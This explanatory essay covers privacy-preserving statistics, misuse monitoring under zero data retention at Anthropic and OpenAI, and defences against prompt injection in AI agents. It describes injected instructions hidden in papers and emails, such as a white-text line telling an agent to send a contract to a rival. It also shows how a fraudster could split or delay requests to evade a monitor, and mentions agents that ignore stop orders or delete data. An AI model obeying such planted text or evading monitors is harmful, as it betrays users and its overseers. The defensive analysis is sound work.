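A replicable algorithm can be made private by splitting a larger dataset into many groups and running the algorithm on each with the same seed. Most groups give the same answer. Each person belongs to only one group and can change only that group's answer, so a standard private method can pick out the most common answer. The amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε. At ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, that means about 28 times as much data, before accounting for unspecified constants in the theorem.

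Turning a private algorithm into a reproducible one takes more data than the reverse. The first step is to strengthen the privacy until two fresh samples give each output nearly the same probability. The second is to draw the output so that two runs with the same seed usually agree.

Replicability depends on how a program uses its randomness, while privacy depends only on the probabilities of its outputs, as Kalavasis, Moran and colleagues (2023) explain in *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms*. Suppose a private algorithm answers "yes" with probability 70% on one sample and 72% on another. If both runs take the same random number between 0 and 1 from a shared seed and answer "yes" whenever it is below their own probability, they disagree only when the number falls between 0.70 and 0.72, which happens 2% of the time. If each run first scrambles the seed with its own data,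 the draws are effectively independent and the runs disagree 41% of the time. The two versions are equally private because they answer "yes" equally often on any given dataset.

This conversion turns a private algorithm that needs n records into a replicable one that needs roughly n², so a study of 1,000 people would need about a million. Bun and colleagues show that some problems require an increase of this size. To estimate how common each of d yes-or-no traits is, a private algorithm needs about √d records and a replicable one about d, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 traits, the private algorithm needs about 100 records and the replicable one about 10,000. There is no such gap for some other problems, such as picking the right rule from a finite list when one rule fits the data perfectly.

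The proof also requires a finite set of possible outputs, and the known ways of coordinating the draws can take exponential time, so it doesn't offer a practical way to train a large neural network. Kalavasis and colleagues independently proved a similar equivalence for classification that also covers some infinite settings, but their proof doesn't show how to do the conversion.

### A problem that is easy privately and hard replicably

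No algorithm can do the conversion quickly in every case unless public-key encryption is broken. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. In some schemes, anyone can also turn one encryption of a bit into a new, random-looking encryption of the same bit without learning what the bit is.

Bun and colleagues use such a scheme to build a problem in which the dataset contains many encryptions of the same bit and the task is to output any encryption of that bit. A private algorithm can essentially pick one record at random and refresh it.

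A fast replicable algorithm would let an attacker read encrypted bits:

1. He encrypts 0 many times, runs the algorithm on the results with some seed, and gets an output c₀.
2. He does the same with 1, using the same seed, and gets c₁.
3. He takes an encrypted bit he can't read, makes many fresh versions of it and runs the algorithm on those.
4. Because the algorithm is replicable, the output is very probably c₀ if the bit is 0 and c₁ if it is 1.

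This problem rules out a fast general-purpose converter, but nobody would want to solve it in practice, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary medical statistics or image classification are hard to do replicably.

### Making robust estimators private

Privacy has a similar connection with robustness, at least in statistics. An estimator is robust in this sense if its answer stays accurate when someone corrupts a fraction of the data. For example, nine hospital stays of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 60 days have a mean of 11 and a median of 5. If somebody changes the 60 to 600, the mean rises to 71 but the median stays at 5.

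The median's robustness does not by itself make it private, and *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Robustness usually assumes that most of the data comes from a well-behaved source, while privacy has to hold for any data. Privacy must also protect people with ordinary values. If the patient who stayed 5 days had stayed 8, the median would have been 6, so publishing the exact median reveals something about him.

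Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, proved that a robust estimator can nevertheless serve as the raw material for a private one. The idea is to score each candidate answer by how many records would have to change before the estimator gave it. Here, 5 has a score of 0, 6 has a score of 1, 7 has a score of 2 and 60 has a score of 4. The private algorithm then picks an answer at random, giving each one a weight of

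e^(−ε × score / 2)

One person can change any score by at most 1, so the probabilities stay close. With nine patients and ε = 1, the absurd answer 60 still has 14% of the correct answer's weight. With thousands of patients, reaching an absurd answer would take thousands of changes, so its weight would be practically zero.

This works with any suitable robust estimator, but the general version can be far too slow to run. It also needs limits on the range of possible answers unless the estimator meets an extra condition. Hopkins and colleagues found fast versions for some important problems. Their method for learning a bell-shaped distribution over d measurements needs about d² records, while earlier fast methods that were both private and robust needed at least about d^3.5. For 100 measurements, that is 10,000 records instead of 10 million, again ignoring constants.

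The converse is partly true, because a private algorithm that almost never fails must also be robust. For example, if an algorithm with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 fails only once in a billion runs, corrupting 20 records can raise its chance of failure by a factor of at most e^10, to about one in 45,000. Most fast private estimators fail too often for this to help. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses both directions, the first to build private algorithms and the converse to show that some problems are computationally hard to solve privately.

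These theorems don't contradict the finding that adversarial training exposes training data, because they are about corrupted training records, while adversarial training protects a finished model against altered inputs.

### Weak random numbers and porous noise

Proofs of differential privacy assume perfect randomness, which software doesn't have. Python's standard random module and many statistics packages use a generator called the Mersenne Twister. Holohan (2023), in *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy*, notes that anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs can work out the generator's internal state and predict the rest. A cryptographic generator prevents this only if its seed is hard to guess. People who choose seeds by hand often pick 0, 1, 42 or 1234, and even a random 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values.

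An attacker can try every possible 32-bit seed. Suppose a hospital publishes 20 noisy counts, each to one decimal place, and generates all the noise from one such seed. For each seed, the attacker subtracts the noise it would produce and checks whether the results are whole numbers, as true counts must be. A wrong seed has about a 1 in 10 chance of passing this check for one count and about a 1 in 10^20 chance of passing it for all 20, so the only seed left will almost certainly be the right one.

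The US Census Bureau needed far more randomness than this. Garfinkel and Leclerc (2020), in *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy*, estimated that protecting the 2020 census would take about 90 terabytes of random bytes. The Bureau planned to seed a cryptographic generator from two sources, because outside reviewers didn't want to rely on Intel's hardware alone. It also published the source code of its test system, though it had never released the details of its older methods. Differential privacy makes it safe for an agency to publish its code, as long as it keeps the random numbers secret.

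Even with a secure generator, the arithmetic can reveal private data. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that the usual way of computing Laplace noise in floating point can produce some numbers but never certain others close to them. If the hospital's program can produce 3.1 but not 4.1, a published 415.1 proves that the count was 412 and not 411, even though the seed is secret. The usual fix is to draw whole-number noise with exact arithmetic, so that every result is possible from either count. This also makes the calculation easier to repeat on another machine, because there is no rounding.

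*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) says that seeds should never be saved. This is stricter than logging seeds secretly, which makes sense for investigating a chatbot's answers, but it is mostly justified for published statistics. While the hospital still has the patients' records, a thief who can reach both the records and the seed gains little from the seed. Once the hospital has deleted the records, a thief could use an old seed and the published 415.1 to recover the exact count. A hospital that keeps the seed for an internal audit should therefore guard it as carefully as the records and delete it no later than it deletes them.

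Developers can make tests reproducible without giving up privacy. Holohan recommends fixed seeds for tests on data that isn't sensitive, and a cryptographic random number generator for publishing results about real people. *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024) describes how developers had to change existing code, replacing an insecure generator from the standard C library with the operating system's secure one.

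### How to audit a privacy claim without the data

An auditor can test a company's privacy claim with records she has made up. The company mixes half of these "canaries" into the training data, and she attacks the finished model to guess which ones it used. If she correctly flags 30% of the included canaries and wrongly flags 1% of the others, then, ignoring δ,

ε ≥ ln(0.30 / 0.01) ≈ 3.4

A claim of ε = 0.5 would be false, because a true ε of 0.5 would let her flag at most about 1.65% of the included canaries at that error rate.

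An auditor learns much less from a failed attack than from a successful one, because somebody else may have a better attack. The number of canaries also limits what she can show. If she tested 1,000 of each kind independently and never guessed wrong, she could still only say with reasonable confidence that ε is at least about 5.8. Disproving a claim of ε = 8 would take about 9,000 of each. The most direct method trains a new model for every test, which is impractical for large models. In 2023, researchers at Google showed how to audit with a single training run by tossing a coin to decide whether to include each of many canaries, although this usually gives a weaker bound.

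The company also has to treat the canaries like everyone else's records. If it recognises them and leaves them out of training, the audit result will look excellent whether or not the other records are protected.

Impagliazzo and colleagues cite results showing that privacy is fundamentally hard to verify. An auditor who can only query a training algorithm can't confirm strong privacy with a practical number of queries, and checking the code is computationally hard in general. Replicability is much easier to test. The auditor runs the algorithm on 300 pairs of fresh samples from one data source, using the same random seed for both runs in a pair and a new seed for each pair. If the two outputs match in every pair, then ρ, the probability that two such runs differ, is very probably below 1%, at least for data from that source.

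### Why it is hard to prove that a record was deleted

When a typical patient asks a company to remove her record from a model, she can't confirm the removal by testing the new model. The original model hardly memorised her record, so the new one behaves almost the same.

Good privacy makes it harder to test whether a company has removed a person's data from a model. If the model was trained with differential privacy at a small ε, no test of the model can reliably show whether the company complied with her deletion request. If the training is replicable, the weights will usually be identical with or without her data. In both cases deletion matters less to her privacy, but the law may still require it, and she can't confirm it by testing the model.

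She might have better luck if she had put a long random phrase in her data. If the old model completes the phrase and the new one doesn't, something has changed. But the company could have blocked that phrase with a filter without changing the weights.

The company can offer evidence about its procedure instead. It could commit to a list of training records, show that hers isn't on it, and prove that training on that list gives the published weights. An exact check requires repeatable training, and the company should use fresh secret noise, or it will recreate the problem of the count that fell from 415.1 to 414.1. Even then, someone could have changed one digit of her record so that it no longer matches, or kept a copy on a backup disk, and nobody can prove from the weights that no copy exists anywhere.

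A model's weights may not show which records a company used to train it. In 2022, Anvith Thudi and colleagues argued that different datasets can lead to the same weights, so a company could present a training history that omits a person's record even though the model was trained on it. Later work found conditions under which such a forgery is impossible. Either way, the evidence comes from how the company ran the training, not from the finished model.

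### Proving that the noise was honest

Secret noise also protects a dishonest publisher. A hospital that wants its count to look higher could report 430 and blame the difference on the noise. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, describe a way to rule this out without revealing the noise:

1. The hospital commits to the data and to a long list of secret bits, and proves that each of these is a 0 or a 1.
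2. The hospital and the checker toss a public coin for every bit. Each picks a random number and commits to it before either reveals theirs, and the sum decides the result.
3. Where the coin lands heads, the hospital flips its secret bit.
4. It adds all the bits to the true count, publishes the total, and proves that the total matches the commitments.

The hospital can't choose the noise because it committed to its bits before the coins were tossed, and the checker never sees those bits, so she can't compute the noise. Readers estimate the count by subtracting half the number of bits from the total.

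With the bound that Biswas and Cormode use, achieving ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million takes about 5,800 bits, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 38, compared with 2.8 for the Laplace noise in the first example. The extra noise would hardly matter to a national statistics office, but it would swamp many of a hospital's smaller counts. The bound is probably loose, so a more careful analysis might show that less noise is enough.

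The guarantee also depends on limits to computing power. Biswas and Cormode prove that no such scheme can be secure against both a publisher and a checker with unlimited computing power. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the hospital's records were correct.

A simpler idea is for the hospital to commit to a seed and prove that the noise came from it. This isn't enough on its own, because the hospital could privately try 1,000 seeds and commit to the one it likes best. With Laplace noise of scale 2, that would typically let it add about 12 to the count. *VDDP* (2025) notes more generally that an ordinary proof of correct computation is too weak for algorithms with many valid outputs. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), each person commits to their data and their own share of the randomness before the server reveals its share. The server's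 share can be public if it is independent of the final output. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) applies the approach to machine learning, with the company and the checker generating the noise together.

A company that trains a private model therefore doesn't have to make all its randomness secret:

| Random choice | Can the seed be public? | Why |
|---|---|---|
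| All choices in a test on invented records | Yes | Nobody's privacy is at stake |
| Starting weights | Yes | They don't depend on the data, and an auditor can check that nobody chose them to plant a backdoor |
| Shift of the rounding intervals in a replicable algorithm | Yes | It isn't there to hide anything |
| Checker's share of a joint seed | Yes, once the company has committed to its own share | The company's share keeps the noise secret |
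| Which records go into each training batch | Usually no | The privacy calculation often assumes that nobody knows |
| Noise added to counts, gradients or weights | No | Anyone could subtract it or replay the training |

An internal auditor who has the records and the secret seeds can repeat the training run exactly if the hardware and software are deterministic. Outsiders can repeat the tests on invented records and check the proofs, but they can't rerun the training on real people's data.

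## Can a provider detect misuse without reading customers' data?

Private training protects the people whose records went into a model, but customers reveal new information every time they use it. A bank's prompts may contain loan files, and a law firm's may contain a client's defence. Many such companies want a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider keeps no copy. But the provider also has to stop people from using its models for crime, and some crimes can be detected only by comparing requests made days apart.

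In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite positions on this conflict, then moved towards the same approach. In both companies' newer systems, software still reads the customer's text, but the provider's staff don't.

### Ten ordinary requests

Suppose a thief steals a building firm's access key and uses its account with an AI service to plan an invoice fraud, in which the firm's clients would send their payments to him. Over two weeks, in separate sessions, he asks the model to find out from a client's public website who handles its payments, to make a letter about new bank details sound friendlier, to translate the letter into Dutch, and to sort a list of invoices by due date. A firm that really had changed banks would ask for the same things, so a filter that checks each request separately has no good reason to refuse any of them.

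The requests are suspicious only in combination. Suppose thieves control one account in 100,000, and each of these requests is three times as common in a thief's account as in an honest one. After one such request, the chance that a thief controls the account is about 3 in 100,000. Ten linked requests multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which brings the chance to about 37%.

That figure treats every request as separate evidence. But an honest firm that changes banks makes many of these requests together, so the true chance is lower, and a monitor would flag some honest firms.

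Real attacks also spread across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect this repetition. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Monitoring without earlier requests can miss accidents too. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop, which a monitor can recognise only if it has seen the order to stop.

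A provider could try deleting the text of requests and keeping only short notes about it. Zero data retention already allows some of this, as Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers (programs that score requests for signs of misuse) even for customers whose prompts it deletes. But in the invoice fraud, a classifier would probably give each of the ten requests a low score, just as it would for ordinary requests. The useful clue is that the letter and the list of invoices concern the same client, which the provider would learn from the deleted text.

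Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. The companies therefore had to decide what the system would retain and who could read it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for organisations with zero data retention. The class included Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Consumer plans were unaffected because Anthropic already kept those users' conversations.

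Anthropic promised that its employees would open a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would view these conversations in software that prevented copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log would record every access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days, except for conversations that a safety investigation or the law required it to keep longer.

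A later version of the page, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, has looser wording. It replaces "potential serious harm" with "potential harm", gives flagged content only as an example of when a review can take place, and drops the restriction on copying. Anthropic can now keep a conversation past 30 days because of an automated flag, with no mention of an investigation. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, but a customer's lawyers can rely only on the wording.

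There is a good case for keeping logs. Security teams routinely record who logged in and which files they opened, because they can't reconstruct a break-in without records. Large companies also monitor their staff for signs of theft or sabotage, and an AI agent with access to company systems can do as much damage as a dishonest employee. Stolen credentials are a particular problem because the thief appears to be the customer, who may need the provider's help to notice that anything is wrong.

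Prompts reveal more than most security logs. An access log shows that a lawyer opened a case file, while a prompt may contain the file itself. Customers told Anthropic that rules in their industries tightly govern who may see privileged legal material, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. Even a trustworthy Anthropic reviewer might not be allowed to see this material. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that storing data with another company also meant notifying the customers' own customers and updating contracts.

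*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies complained the rule made these models hard to use with sensitive information. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic had written that the policy would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow.

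Stored logs are also a target for thieves. If a provider keeps prompts for 30 days and a company sends 100,000 a day, the store always holds about three million of that company's prompts. A thief who breaks into the provider's systems could reach many companies' prompts at once. Deleting data sooner reduces this risk but also makes the monitor easier to evade. Even with a 30-day window, a fraudster who waits five weeks between steps never has two steps in the store at the same time.

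### OpenAI's limited signal

OpenAI announced a different approach, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. The customer keeps its prompts and the model's answers on infrastructure it controls, and an automated system looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

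When the system finds a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the suspected activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff don't see the text, even after an alert. The one exception, which already applied under zero data retention, is for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images and has people review them because the law requires it to report such material.

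OpenAI began rolling the system out in September, according to the Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. Two weeks later, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

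### Anthropic moves the records to the customer

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a security group for large banks helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what data automated review could access, and when a person could look at it. A public beta opened on 23 November.

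The customer keeps the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated software examines a moving window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Metz reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software in occasional 15-minute scans. Pogorelec reports that for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays in that company's environment.

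"Zero data retention" is narrower here than customers might expect. Metz reports that customers still have to keep prompts and responses for 30 days, though now in their own storage. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that the arrangement on Anthropic's own platform covers requests through its main programming interface, but doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. A company that uses those features has to check separately what Anthropic stores.

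Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company that wants all the protection has to turn on each of them.

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary zero data retention. It had argued in June that it could not detect some attacks without stored data, so it accepted a period of weaker detection for these customers. The exception doesn't refute that argument, but it suggests that Anthropic considered the added risk from these customers tolerable for a few months. Established companies are less likely than anonymous users to plan attacks themselves, although attackers can still steal their credentials.

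Both companies also had commercial reasons for their positions. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. OpenAI could win over customers who disliked Anthropic's rule.

### A false alarm under each design

Suppose a bank's fraud department asks a model for realistic letters about changed bank details to use in a training course. A monitor flags the requests because they look much like a thief's.

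Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could open the conversation, see that the letters are for a course and close the case. The bank might never learn of the review, but someone outside the bank would have read its text.

With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would learn only that the bank's account had triggered, say, a serious fraud alert. It couldn't see the course outline that explains the letters. If OpenAI restricted the account, the bank could check its own records and appeal, but proving its innocence might require sharing some of the text that the system was built to protect. The bank could easily share a training letter, but a law firm defending someone accused of fraud might not be free to share the evidence.

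With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank receives a "Safety Case" that lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, but contains no prompts or responses. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the bank's security team reviews the conversations and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't read the conversations, so it has to decide how much to trust the bank's report.

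| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the text? | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company for customers of Amazon Bedrock or Google | On infrastructure the customer controls, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys? | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
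| What can the provider's staff see? | The text of flagged conversations | Category and severity of the alert | An alert and data about the monitoring, but no text |
| Who reviews an alert? | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer investigates, and OpenAI decides whether to act against the account | The customer's security team |
| How can the customer correct an error? | Anthropic's policy page gives no procedure | By appealing to OpenAI and, if it chooses, sharing the relevant text | By reporting its findings to Anthropic, whose announcement gives no formal appeal procedure |

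The customer may not be able to read everything in its own storage. According to Exame, Anthropic's documentation describes encrypted records that the customer's staff can't read directly, which can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning. Anthropic may want to protect the raw reasoning from copying and leaks. But a security team that can't open these records may need its own logs to look up a flagged conversation.

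Gogia argues that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer instead of removing it. A large bank already has a security team that can do this work, but a company with ten employees may have nobody who can tell a clever fraud from a false alarm.

### Attacks that are harder to see from outside

Having a customer review its own alerts works badly if the person who receives them is the culprit. A fraudster who has taken over an administrator's account could read the Safety Case, report that everything is fine and change his methods. Anthropic's copy of the alert offers some protection, because its staff would notice repeated serious alerts from one customer and could question or suspend the account. But they couldn't tell whether the alerts came from a persistent fraudster or from an anti-fraud department running a long training course.

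Separate storage can also hide attacks that use several companies' accounts. If the thief spread his ten requests over five stolen accounts, each account would contain only two, and the earlier calculation would put the chance of a thief in any one account at about 9 in 100,000. A provider with all the text in one place could search for the same letter across customers, but a monitor that checks each customer's storage separately would miss the connection unless it could compare something from each.

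The provider could collect a compact fingerprint of each letter and look for close matches. But fingerprints that match when texts are similar also reveal that two customers are working on similar things, such as a confidential merger. The more information the provider collects to link customers, the closer it gets to keeping the central log that they objected to.

These weaknesses don't make the June rule better overall. If a bank responds to central logging by keeping its staff off the model, the provider learns nothing about that bank's risks. The staff may also turn to another provider with weaker monitoring.

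### Can customers trust the monitor?

Encryption protects stored text from someone who steals the disk, but the monitor has to decrypt the text to examine it. The customer therefore has to trust that the monitoring program sends out only the alert and keeps nothing else. Gogia thinks such a system is entirely feasible and that the difficult part is verifying it.

Attestation by protected hardware could help once someone has inspected the program's code. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such tools can strengthen both privacy and safety checks.

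Restricting alerts to a few possible values limits how much data a faulty or malicious program can leak. With ten categories of misuse and three levels of severity, for example, each alert has 30 possible values and can carry just under 5 bits of information. A program that sent 100 false alerts a day could leak about 490 bits a day, enough for about 60 letters of text. This assumes that the program can send data out only through alerts and that their timing carries no extra information. The customer can partly enforce these limits by controlling the network connections and counting the alerts.

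Even alerts that work as intended reveal something about a customer's activity. A series of severe biology alerts from a drug company might hint at the subject of its unpublished research, so the provider should protect alerts as confidential data too.

OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, a service that uses protected hardware to hide text from OpenAI's own systems while the model is running. Any check for misuse would then have to happen inside the protected hardware or on the customer's side. In November, only a small group of companies had access. OpenAI had not yet disclosed how the service works in detail or who was testing it, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*.

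### How well does the monitoring work?

Neither company gave a detection rate or a false alarm rate when it announced its system. OpenAI planned to publish a technical white paper in September that might have included these figures, but it is unclear whether the paper appeared. The customers quoted in Anthropic's announcement mostly praise their control over the data. Several of them helped design the system, and their approval is good evidence that it meets their storage requirements but no evidence that the monitor catches attacks.

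The false alarm rate matters because serious misuse is rare. Suppose a bank runs 20,000 agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Its security team would get 20 false alarms a day. With one real attack a month, the team would have to read about 600 false alarms for each attack, and might start closing cases without checking them properly.

Abdullahi reports that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated Anthropic's system during private testing. Companies like these can count false alarms because their staff review flagged conversations, but they can't count the attacks the monitor missed.

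An independent tester could measure how many attacks the monitor misses by staging harmless ones in a consenting customer's account. She would spread each one over several sessions, as in the invoice fraud, and mix it with ordinary work. If the monitor caught all of 30 independently staged attacks, she could say with about 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of attacks like these. She would also have to try slower attacks and attacks spread over several companies, because a 30-day window and separate storage make those the most likely to be missed.

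## Which ideas from computer security have to be restated for AI models?

Much of AI security needs only established tools. The new misuse monitors, for example, protect customers' prompts with encrypted storage, separate keys and access logs, which banks have used for decades. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) treats the theft of model weights by someone who breaks into a provider's servers as the ordinary risk of keeping confidential data on a machine connected to the internet.

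His advice for agents is traditional too. He says a company should treat the model as "maximally malicious" and limit what it can do. This is the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its task needs. On this view, the agent that deleted the customer table was just a misconfigured program. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025) want new rules for AI, but they concede in *Mind the Gap* that conventional security incidents are still more common than attacks on AI itself.

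The traditional view of computer security works well for everything around the model. It helps less with the model itself, because several security concepts assume that somebody wrote the program's behaviour line by line.

### Integrity when nothing has been altered

Engineers usually check integrity by looking for unauthorised changes, for example by comparing hashes. Rescorla describes a case that would pass any such check. In 2025 a researcher found hidden instructions in 18 papers on a preprint site, some of them demanding a positive review. If a journal's model follows such an instruction and praises the paper, the model's weights and the uploaded file are both unchanged. The author was entitled to edit the paper, but the review now serves the author's interests instead of the journal's.

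For AI models, integrity is best restated to cover who influenced an output, as well as whether anyone changed the system. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, describes the goal as keeping untrusted data from having unauthorised influence over tool calls, stored memories and other changes. For example, when an AI model reviews a research paper, the paper's evidence should influence the review, but commands hidden in its text should not.

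Integrity for an AI model has to cover what influences its outputs as well as whether its bytes have changed. The older ideas still apply, since computer scientists had a theory of how to regulate information flows by 1976, and a hash is still the way to find out whether somebody swapped the weights. But influence is much harder to check than bytes, especially when the output is an opinion rather than an action.

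### Separating instructions from data

A well-written program sends a database its command and the customer's name separately, so if a customer registers as "delete all tables", the database only stores that text as a name. A language model has no such separation between its command and the document it is given. Developers put markers between the two, but Rescorla notes that these don't reliably stop the model from confusing them.

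Developers also train models to ignore commands in documents, with some success. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models resisted all 20 attempts to make them misdirect a payment. But a model that passes 20 tests could still fail about 14% of the time, and a real attacker would adapt. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which attackers defeated one combination of such defences every time and 12 other defences with similar ease.

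A more dependable approach is to accept that the model will sometimes confuse instructions with data, and to use ordinary software around the model to keep the two separate. In this method, called information-flow control, the software tracks where each piece of information came from and uses fixed rules to decide which of the model's commands to carry out.

### An email agent with labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind at Microsoft, called FIDES. Each piece of data has a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Text that draws on several sources gets the stricter label on both counts. It is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. If R(x) and R(y) are the permitted readers of x and y, then

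R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Suppose Dana, who works in purchasing, asks an agent to read a supplier's latest email, compare it with the confidential contract and send her manager a summary. The labels develop as follows:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | Yes | Anyone |
| Supplier's email | No | Dana, her manager, the supplier |
| Contract | Yes | Dana, her manager, the company's lawyer |
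| Everything the model has read so far | No | Dana, her manager |

The email contains a line in white text that tells the agent to send the contract to a rival firm. The model falls for it and issues the command. Before sending anything, the software checks two rules:

- **Trusted action:** The model must have decided to use the tool without reading anything untrusted. It has read the email, so the command fails.
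- **Permitted flow:** Every recipient must be allowed to read the data. The rival isn't on the list, so the command fails again.

The software refuses to send the contract, however persuasive the hidden line was, because neither rule depends on the wording.

Dana's own request is harder to handle. If the company requires every message to satisfy both rules, the software also blocks the summary to her manager, because the model has read an untrusted email. If satisfying either rule is enough, the software sends the summary, but the supplier's text may have distorted it.

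### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES avoids some of these refusals by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. It stores the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can have a second model, which has no tools, compare the email with the contract. It can then send the result to Dana's manager without reading it. The hidden line might cause the second model to write an empty summary, but it can't change the recipient.

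Sometimes the next step depends on what the email says. For example, Dana may want a meeting booked only if the supplier asks for one. The planner can restrict the second model to answering yes or no. An attacker might flip the answer, but a yes or no can't carry an address or a new command. The planner can also open the variable and read the email, but then everything it does afterwards is untrusted.

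CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is stricter. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains how it works:

1. A privileged model writes a plan using only the user's request.
2. A quarantined model without tools processes the untrusted data.
3. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the security policy before every tool call.

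Because CaMeL fixes the plan before it reads any data, it can't handle a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the list determines the steps.

### Security results and lost work

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none with the policy checks on.

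That zero excludes three attacks on FIDES that the benchmark's automatic scoring flagged, which Costa and colleagues dismissed after inspecting them. They also didn't count attacks that only altered a text, such as by biasing a summary, without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets. And they labelled every field that the benchmark uses for attacks as untrusted, whereas a real company has to work out where attacks might come from.

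The checks also prevented a lot of legitimate work. These are the shares of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks provide the security, and hiding text in variables lets the agent complete some of the tasks it would otherwise lose to them, in every category except travel. On travel tasks, GPT-4o handled the variables poorly, but o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's score to 68%. A better model won't solve the problem with many banking tasks, which tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, because the rules are meant to prevent that.

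CaMeL seems to give up even more. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* credits it with "comparable task performance", but two reruns in 2026 found otherwise. Both also tested Progent, a least-privilege system whose rules restrict which tools an agent may use and with what inputs:

| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos* (2026), with two different agent models | CaMeL | 0.2% and 0.4% | 38.0% and 40.4% |
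| | Progent | 11.5% and 5.4% | 78.2% and 82.1% |
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| | Progent | At least 20 of 629 | 59 of 97 |

Both papers promote rival systems, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt the two defences to its test, so the exact figures may be unfair to those defences. In both papers, though, CaMeL blocks more attacks and completes far fewer tasks.

### What the 2026 successors add

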